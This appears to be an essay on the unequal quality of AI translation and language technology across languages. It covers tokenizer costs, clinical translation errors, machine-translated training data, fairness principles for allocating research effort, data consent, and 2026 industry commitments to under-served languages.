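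When an earthquake struck Haiti in January 2010, the big online translation services didn't offer Haitian Creole, the language that nearly all Haitians speak. Volunteers, many of them Haitians living abroad, translated tens of thousands of survivors' text messages so that rescuers could read them. Microsoft researchers built a translation system in less than five days, as William Lewis recounted in *Haitian Creole* (2010). They could do this partly because Carnegie Mellon University had kept text from an earlier project and released it after the earthquake.

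Haiti is the clearest case of earlier neglect leaving people without a translation tool when they needed one. Volunteers partly made up for the missing tool, and nobody measured how much harm the delay caused.

Speakers of most large languages already have some machine translation system when a disaster strikes. Google Translate alone has more than a billion monthly users (Colliander 2026, *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*). When an earthquake hit Myanmar in March 2025, Google Translate had offered Burmese for about ten years. But in the clinic test a year later, its voice mode got more than half of the Burmese passages clinically wrong. Emergency messages are often shorter and simpler than a doctor's explanation, so the error rate in a disaster might be lower, but it could still be serious.

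### The cost of a request

Language models divide text into units called tokens, and companies usually charge developers by the token. To choose the tokens, a program starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs together most often in a large sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens, while words in other languages stay in several pieces. Text in languages such as Gujarati and Burmese also starts out in more pieces, because the standard encoding uses three bytes for each of their letters and one for an English letter.

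Extra tokens also slow the model down, because it writes one token at a time, and they reduce how much text it can consider at once. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov et al., 2023) found that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another.

In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o greatly narrowed the gap in token counts. OpenAI published the number of tokens that one short greeting needed in 20 languages before and after the change, and the ratios to English here are calculated from those counts.

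| Language | Tokens before | Ratio to English | Tokens with GPT-4o | Ratio to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27 | 1.0 | 24 | 1.0 |
| German | 34 | 1.3 | 29 | 1.2 |
| Hindi | 90 | 3.3 | 31 | 1.3 |
| Tamil | 116 | 4.3 | 35 | 1.5 |
| Gujarati | 145 | 5.4 | 33 | 1.4 |
| Telugu | 159 | 5.9 | 45 | 1.9 |

At the same price per token, a request that cost $1.00 in English would have cost about $5.40 in Gujarati before the change and $1.40 after it. One greeting is a tiny sample, and OpenAI's list left out Bengali, Burmese and Amharic. Other companies divide text differently, so these ratios don't apply to every current model. Still, they show that a developer can remove most of the extra cost by choosing tokens from a better mix of languages, without researching each one separately.

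### Whether people use AI less

*AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) compared Microsoft's estimates of the share of people who use AI in different countries. After allowing for social, economic and demographic differences, it found that the share was about 20% lower in countries with low-resource languages. This is a relative difference, so 8% of people would use AI instead of 10%, for example.

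The result suggests that language matters beyond wealth, but a comparison between countries can't rule out other causes. Countries with low-resource languages may also have fewer local AI services or fewer office jobs in which people would use them. The study also can't separate the effect of bad translation from that of other faults, such as chatbots having little information about local conditions.

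The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026) compares the number of speakers of each language with the number of web addresses in it. English has nearly half of all addresses. The comparison shows why models might work badly in many languages, but not whether people use those models less as a result.

If AI gives worse answers in someone's language, they have a good reason to use it less. In 2025 Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation* tested three models on questions that refugees ask, and linguists made 655 evaluations of the answers. Those in Sorani Kurdish and Pashto fell furthest behind the English ones. One question came from an undocumented person with chest pain, night sweats and weight loss who couldn't see a doctor. Gemini sometimes refused to suggest herbal remedies and urged professional care when the question was in English, but it never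 refused in Arabic, Pashto or Kurdish. The group campaigns against unsupervised machine translation, and newer models may do better.

Surangika Ranathunga, whose counts of research on low-resource languages appeared earlier, expects people to drift towards the languages that AI serves better. In Massey University's *AI speaks English*, she adds that most tutoring systems and learning materials are designed for English, so students who use other languages get less help. So far there is little direct evidence for or against her forecast of a drift.

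### Bad translations as training data

Poor translation can also make later models worse. People and companies publish unchecked machine translations online, and developers collect this text and train new models on it, mistakes included. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) found that machine translations make up a large share of all web text in low-resource languages. This text also tends to be short and simple, because websites often translate low-quality content into many languages at once.

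Wikipedia has the same problem. In 2025, volunteers on four African-language editions told MIT Technology Review that they estimated 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. Even a lower share would matter, because Wikipedia can be one of the largest sources of text in a small language.

Bad text can most easily outnumber genuine text in languages that have little of it. The humanitarian group CLEAR Global counts 1.6 billion strings of text for Dutch, which has 23 million speakers, and 3.1 million for Hausa, which has 63 million. Dutch has about 1,400 times as much text per speaker. Ten million bad sentences would hardly change the Dutch total, but they would outnumber the Hausa text three to one.

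Developers often train models on machine-made text on purpose, and it isn't always harmful. When they use back-translation to train a model to produce Hausa, the errors are in the machine-made English, which is only the input. A bad Hausa web page puts errors in the language the model is learning to produce. Filters can remove some of these pages, but they also work worst in languages with little good text to compare against. To measure the damage, developers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the suspect pages and have speakers rate the output.

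### When a poor translation is better than none

The harm from a bad translation depends on what the person would have had otherwise. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred a language other than English received their discharge instructions in that language. For most of the others, the alternative to machine translation was probably English, perhaps with a relative's help. Wu, Mackey and colleagues found no potentially harmful errors in ChatGPT-4's translations into Albanian, Portuguese and Vietnamese, though they tested only four sets of instructions.

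A patient who can't read English would probably be better off with a Spanish translation that has an important error in 7% of its sections than with the English page. In Somali, where 92% of sections have such an error, the English page might be safer because the patient would know to ask for help. Fluent mistakes are especially risky because the patient may not notice them. A patient who reads "anti-tank missile" will ask a pharmacist, but may simply take a wrong dose that looks plausible.

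Many people already have a second language that works well for them. A Welsh speaker who reads English fluently loses little if the Welsh translation is bad, while a migrant who speaks only Somali may lose a great deal. Better written translation won't help people who don't read well in any language, or those who are offline, whom the International Telecommunication Union estimated at 2.2 billion in 2025.

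These obstacles often occur together, so a simple comparison of rich and poor countries can't separate them. A more informative study would follow people who can already read and get online, before and after a service adds their language or greatly improves its translation. If poor translation was holding them back, their use should rise faster than that of similar people whose translation didn't change. The eBay study used this design for trade, and a hospital could use it to measure return visits and medication errors. Google's addition of Tetun offered a chance to try it in schools. The heavy use of tetun.org shows that many people in Timor-Leste can get online and read a translation, but not how much they learn from it.

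## What would be a fair way to share out the effort?

The gap between German and Bengali is unjust only if Bengali speakers are losing something they have a claim to, and somebody able to provide it owes it to them. The hospital studies are good evidence of loss for Somali speakers, but not for Bengali speakers, because GPT-4o translated Bengali about as well as professionals did. Whether anybody owes them more depends partly on who is paying. A German ministry that funds research on German does nothing obviously unfair. A company may owe nothing to people who aren't its customers, unless it built its product from their text or promised to serve everybody.

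One defence of the gap is that it reflects work already done. Choudhury and Deshpande (2021), in *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, call this the desert principle. It accepts unequal performance when the cause is unequal work on each language, but not when the cause is luck, such as Dutch being more like English than Japanese is. This is a weak justification to offer speakers, since a child in Dhaka had no say in how many researchers worked on Bengali.

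Even people who agree that the neglected speakers have a claim disagree about how to share out the effort.

### Equal speakers or equal languages

In the demand formula that Blasi and colleagues use, every speaker counts equally when the exponent τ is 1, and every language counts equally when it is 0. Using five technologies as examples, they also looked at which languages would raise the coverage score most if their technology improved. With τ near 1, these are Mandarin, Hindi, Spanish and other very large languages. With values in between, they are languages that have many speakers but are badly served, such as Amharic, Bengali, Yoruba, Urdu and Oromo. With τ near 0, they include Warlpiri in central Australia, Northern Sámi in Scandinavia and Itelmen in the Russian Far East.

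The case for τ = 1 is that a person's need for a translated prescription doesn't shrink because many other people speak the same language. The main objection is that small communities would always come last, although they didn't choose to be small. Supporters can reply that any other rule makes some people count for less than others. At τ = 0, for example, one speaker of a language with 10,000 speakers counts as much as 10,000 speakers of a language with 100 million.

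People who favour τ = 0 care about languages as well as speakers. A language carries knowledge and a community's identity, and nobody can replace it once the last speakers die. But this is a better argument for recordings, dictionaries and teaching materials than for translation, which many small communities don't treat as their top priority.

The three invented languages used earlier to explain τ, with 100 million, 1 million and 10,000 speakers, can illustrate the effect of the choice. If researchers raise utility by 0.3 in one of them, the coverage score rises by 0.3 times that language's share of demand. The table gives the rise in points, on a scale where the full score is 100.

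| Language improved | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million speakers | 29.7 | 27.0 | 10 |
| 1 million speakers | 0.30 | 2.7 | 10 |
| 10,000 speakers | 0.003 | 0.27 | 10 |

If all three languages improve by the same amount, the largest comes first at every τ above 0, and all three tie at 0. A low τ only reduces the advantage of size, so that other differences can decide the order.

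Cost is one such difference. Suppose the largest language already has good systems, so that another 0.3 would cost $50 million. The middle language has plenty of unused text and needs only $1 million. The smallest has hardly any text, so somebody would have to record and transcribe speech, at a cost of $2 million. The points gained per million dollars are:

| Language improved | Cost | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0 |
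|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million speakers | $50 million | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.2 |
| 1 million speakers | $1 million | 0.30 | 2.7 | 10 |
| 10,000 speakers | $2 million | 0.0015 | 0.14 | 5 |

The order is now different in every column. The middle language overtakes the largest once τ falls below 0.85, and the smallest does so below 0.35. With costs like these, counting speakers even somewhat unequally changes which language comes first.

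The room left for improvement matters too. If researchers could raise any language to the best possible performance, the gain would be its share of demand times 1 − u, where u is its present utility. A smaller language would then come before a larger one if

(n_large / n_small)^τ < (1 − u_small) / (1 − u_large)

In 2021, Mandarin's translation score was 0.232 and Bengali's was 0.148. With those scores, Bengali would come first only if τ were below about 0.08. If the scores were instead 0.9 for Mandarin and 0.6 for Bengali, the right-hand side would be 4. Mandarin has 3.9 times as many speakers as Bengali, so Bengali would then come first even at τ = 1. Leading models now translate the best-supplied languages very well, so counting every speaker equally no longer clearly favours more work on Mandarin or Spanish.

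### Return on effort

Dividing by cost is also a moral choice. Its supporters argue that money spent on an expensive improvement could have helped more people elsewhere. Occhini and colleagues similarly call English "overresourced" and argue that another English model adds little, while the same effort on a language with no models would create something new.

This principle can also justify testing general methods on German, if the results carry over to other languages. At τ = 0, a method that raised utility by 0.01 in each of 1,000 languages would be worth about as much as one that raised it by 0.3 in each of 33.

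German and English may not be the best languages for developing such methods. Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar (2022), in *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology*, found that models for Indian languages generally did best when their final training was in Hindi. Choudhury and Deshpande re-examined an experiment that trained a model in one language to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested it in others. Training in Spanish, Greek or Turkish gave better average results than training in English, and training in Swahili gave the highest minimum score across the languages tested. Neither study tested translation, so the best choice for that task could be different.

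The objection to going by return is that it penalises people for speaking a language that is expensive to work on. Somali speakers, for example, didn't choose to have little digital text. Supporters can answer that costs fall after the first investment, so a funder planning more than a year or two ahead should count the later savings. This argument helps a language with millions of speakers more than one with 500, whose costs may never fall far enough to justify the work.

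### Priority for the worst served

The political philosopher John Rawls argued that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the people who are worst off. Choudhury and Deshpande apply this idea to choosing between two multilingual models when each is better in some languages. Developers usually pick the model with the higher average score. Under the Rawlsian rule, they would pick the model that scores higher in its worst language.

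The two rules can favour different models. On a test of labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, XLM-R averaged 72.6 and MMTE averaged 72.3. On their worst languages, XLM-R scored 15.9 and MMTE scored 43.1. Choosing MMTE over XLM-R would lower the average by 0.3 points and nearly triple the lowest score.

Choudhury and Deshpande also offer an argument that doesn't rely on sympathy for the worst off. Suppose nobody knows how much weight each language deserves. Whatever the weights, the weighted average can't be lower than the lowest score, and it equals the lowest score if all the weight falls on the worst language:

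min over w of Σ w_l × u_l = min over l of u_l

Raising the lowest score therefore raises the result that a developer can guarantee under any weights. This would also deal with uncertainty about τ, but only by preparing for the absurd case in which a single language with 50 speakers deserves all the weight.

A more basic problem with using the rule to share out research is that thousands of languages have no translation system, so the lowest score stays at zero whichever language researchers help. Choudhury and Deshpande suggest breaking ties by comparing the second-lowest scores, then the third-lowest, and so on. With thousands of zeros, that would favour getting as many languages as possible slightly above zero, even if none of the translations were usable. Counting only usable translations would avoid this, but somebody would have to decide what is usable for each purpose.

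It's also doubtful that "worst off" should describe a language, because Rawls was concerned with people's prospects in life as a whole. A Northern Sámi speaker in Norway usually speaks Norwegian as well and lives in one of the world's richest countries, while a Bengali speaker may have better translation and much worse prospects. Choudhury and Deshpande acknowledge that they apply fairness to languages rather than speakers. They do so because test sets give a score for each language but don't measure how useful a system is to the people who speak it. The rule therefore makes more sense for choosing between finished models, as they propose, than for deciding where research money should go.

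### Less inequality overall

Khanuja and colleagues look at the whole spread of performance instead of only the worst language. They add the Gini coefficient to the coverage score, which they calculate with τ = 1. For n languages with average utility ū, the coefficient is

G = Σ |u_i − u_j| / (2n²ū)

where the sum runs over every ordered pair of languages. Suppose the three invented languages start with utilities of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, from largest to smallest, which gives G = 0.33. Raising one of them by 0.3 has these effects:

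| Language improved | Gini afterwards | Fall in Gini | Rise in coverage score (τ = 1) | Sum of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million speakers | 0.40 | −0.07 | 0.297 | 0.23 |
| 1 million speakers | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.003 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 speakers | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.00003 | 0.20 |

The standard objection to measuring inequality is that making everyone equally badly off would count as progress. If all three utilities fell to 0.1, the Gini coefficient would be 0, which means perfect equality. Khanuja and colleagues avoid this problem by adding the two measures together. That fall would cut the coverage score by 0.60 and the Gini coefficient by only 0.33, so the combined result would be worse.

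But adding them means choosing weights again. The Gini coefficient counts every language equally, so in effect half of the combined measure uses τ = 0. Khanuja and colleagues give the two halves equal weight and say users can change this. In the example, the largest language comes first, but giving the Gini coefficient 12% more weight would put the smallest first.

They used the combined measure to decide how to spend a fixed budget on labelled training examples. First they estimated how much examples in each language would improve performance in every other language. Then they spent the budget one example at a time, each time on the language that would bring the largest total gain. The method therefore accounts for inequality, number of speakers and how much examples in one language help others, but it assumes that an example costs the same in every language.

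Khanuja and colleagues studied the 22 languages listed in India's constitution, which about 97% of the population speaks. They couldn't measure most of the inequality because test sets were missing. For judging whether one sentence follows from another, for example, they had test data only in Hindi and Urdu. India has 121 languages with more than 10,000 speakers, and including the rest would probably have raised the Gini coefficient, because every language with no working system pushes it up. Developers could therefore make their results look fairer by leaving such languages out.

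### Who should pay

The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs asks instead who should bear the burden when people with different languages need to communicate. In *Linguistic Justice for Europe and for the World* (2011), he welcomes the spread of English as a common language. But native English speakers enjoy the benefits without spending years learning it, so they free-ride on everyone else's effort. Van Parijs argues that each language community should contribute in proportion to what it gains.

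Suppose 200 million people learn the language of 400 million others. If each person's gain is the number of new people they can talk to, the learners gain 200 million × 400 million connections in total, and so do the native speakers. These totals are equal, so each community should bear half the cost of the learning, even though only one of them does it.

The same reasoning applies to translation between English and Bengali. English speakers gain readers, customers and sources of information, so they should pay a large part of the cost even if they haven't asked for the system. If a Bangladeshi student gains far more from English textbooks than an English student gains from Bengali ones, that would justify Bengali speakers paying a larger share, but not the whole cost.

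Van Parijs doubted that English-speaking countries would accept a tax for this purpose, and suggested that people elsewhere compensate themselves by making free use of English-language material online. The argument also leaves out what people can afford. If the cost of Albanian–Italian translation were split by benefit, Albanians would pay a much larger share of their incomes than Italians would.

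### The right to refuse

These principles all assume that more attention is a benefit. Some speakers disagree, including those in the survey by Mager and colleagues who didn't want machines to translate certain subjects. Supporters of community control argue that speakers should decide whether anyone collects data in their language and for what purpose. This limits the other principles but is compatible with them, because a community that doesn't want a translation system has zero demand for one at any value of τ.

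Developers have often collected text without asking permission. E.M. Lewis-Jong, who runs the data-sharing platform Mozilla Data Collective, calls training on text scraped from the internet the "original sin" of many AI tools (Pollard 2026, *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*). The platform is meant to let communities share their data on their own terms.

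It is hard to decide who can give consent on behalf of a language's speakers. No organisation could give or refuse consent for more than 200 million Bengali speakers. In a small community, respected elders might refuse a tool that a young mother wants for talking to a doctor. One answer is to let people withhold their own recordings without stopping their neighbours from sharing theirs. In a small language, this would give the people who withhold their recordings little protection, since a model trained on their neighbours' recordings could translate everyone's conversations.

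Owning data doesn't guarantee control over who uses it, either. Waxal, a Google-funded project, collects speech in African languages through local universities and other partners. The partners own the data and have released it under open licences that allow commercial use, according to TechCabal's *How Google wants to teach AI Africa's 2,000 languages*. They therefore can't easily stop a particular company from using it. A community that wanted to share recordings with schools but not with advertisers would need a more restrictive licence, which would also make the data less useful to other researchers.

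### An index of readiness

Occhini and colleagues built a tool called EQUATE to help governments, funders and developers choose languages. It combines 29 features of each language into three scores, for AI resources, digital infrastructure and social and economic conditions. Leaving aside some adjustments for yes-or-no features, the overall score is the cube root of the three multiplied together:

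S = (G₁ × G₂ × G₃)^(1/3)

A single weak score pulls the result down more than it would in an ordinary average. A language with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 averages 0.63 but gets only 0.43 on the index. A community with plenty of text but poor internet access will rank low, even if its need is great.

The index is most useful for finding languages that developers have overlooked but could help with little effort. Occhini and colleagues identify 597 languages, mostly in Africa and Asia, that have fewer than three models or other language technologies but seem to have the foundations for more. Many people who want to help the worst-served languages first, and many who want the most benefit for the effort, could agree to start with these. Moroccan Arabic also has good conditions but little language technology, which Occhini and colleagues partly attribute to developers preferring the standard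 variety.

EQUATE's creators describe it as a measure of "both the urgency and the feasibility" of development, but they warn that a high score doesn't mean a community wants the technology. They argue that only direct work with speakers can establish that, and the index contains no such information. They set its weights by surveying 30 experts in multilingual language technology and 30 in how people use and adopt technology. A funder who simply followed the ranking would be relying on those experts' views about what makes development possible, without knowing what speakers want.

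### The commitment to reach 3.4 billion people

On 21 September 2026, 60 signatories announced a five-year goal in the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026). They want an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages are under-represented in today's models to be able to use AI tools "in their own language and voice". The signatories include Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, the World Bank, several governments, and many Indian and African organisations, such as the research network Masakhane.

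The goal counts people, so it is close to τ = 1 applied only to languages that are now badly served. Serving all 233 million Bengali speakers would achieve about 7% of the goal, while serving a language with 10,000 speakers would achieve 0.0003%. Anyone working towards it therefore has far more reason to start with Bengali than with Warlpiri. Starting with the largest of these languages would correct much of the imbalance in the 2021 tally, but most of the world's languages would be no better served than they are now.

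The text of the commitment, the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, names no languages and sets no threshold for success, though it says AI must work "well enough for speakers to accomplish what matters to them". Without a threshold, a company could count a language as covered as soon as its model produced any output in it. Pollard gives an example from another Gates Foundation report of why that wouldn't be enough. When a pregnant Malawian woman says her water has broken, a model might translate this as her having "thrown away water".

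It's also unclear who will decide how to share the effort and who will check progress. The signatories plan to work out the coalition's structure and governance over the coming year. Pollard reports that a secretariat will track what each signatory has promised, and that the foundation may encourage partners to fill larger gaps. The coalition also plans to build tests to measure progress, but its members include companies whose own models would be tested. Speakers are also represented unevenly. India and several African countries have many organisations on the list, but no signatory appears to be based in Bangladesh or Myanmar.

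The commitment includes both open data and respect for consent and communities' control of their data. These aims can conflict, as Waxal's licences show. The coalition hasn't yet explained which would come first if a community wanted to limit who could use its recordings.

### Google's programme

Google announced its own plans six days earlier. In *AI for everyone in every language*, Manyika (2026) describes a move beyond text translation towards models that understand languages as people use them. The "every language" in the title is much broader than the company's earlier aims. Google's *3 ways AI is scaling helpful technologies worldwide* promised a model for the 1,000 most spoken languages, and Google Research's *More languages. Fewer barriers* gave the aim as 1,000 languages "and ideally thousands more".

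Google Research counts about 1,300 languages with at least 100,000 speakers, so the 1,000 most spoken must all have more than that. This leaves out Northern Sámi and Warlpiri. A cut-off like this combines two principles. Every language above it gets some support, as it would at τ = 0, and those below it have to wait because they have too few speakers.

Google seems to choose languages for its products by how much people use them. When it extended AI features in its search engine to more African languages, including Hausa, Yoruba, Swahili and Afrikaans, it chose them for their strong and growing use in Google Search, according to Business Report (2026). The article says this reaches the largest communities first, but the choices also include Southern Sotho, which has only about 6 million speakers. Like the requests to tetun.org, searches show only what people ask of a tool they already use.

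Google is funding Project Vaani to record more than 150,000 hours of speech across every district of India. Recording in every district should pick up dialects and small languages that a ranking by size would miss. But Google Research says that only 10% of the recordings get transcribed. Waxal, another Google data collection project, began in Ghana with Akan, Ewe, Dagbani, Dagare and Ikposo. According to Techpoint Africa's *Google is expanding WAXAL beyond 21 languages*, it now covers 27 African languages, and Google plans to work directly with Masakhane's African Languages Hub on adding more.

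Google decides which languages go into its products and tests the models itself before release. Outside researchers can more easily check the results in languages where Waxal's partners have published recordings and transcripts, because they can use these to build their own tests. A model trained on the same recordings could still score too high, so a fair test would need some recordings that Google had never received.
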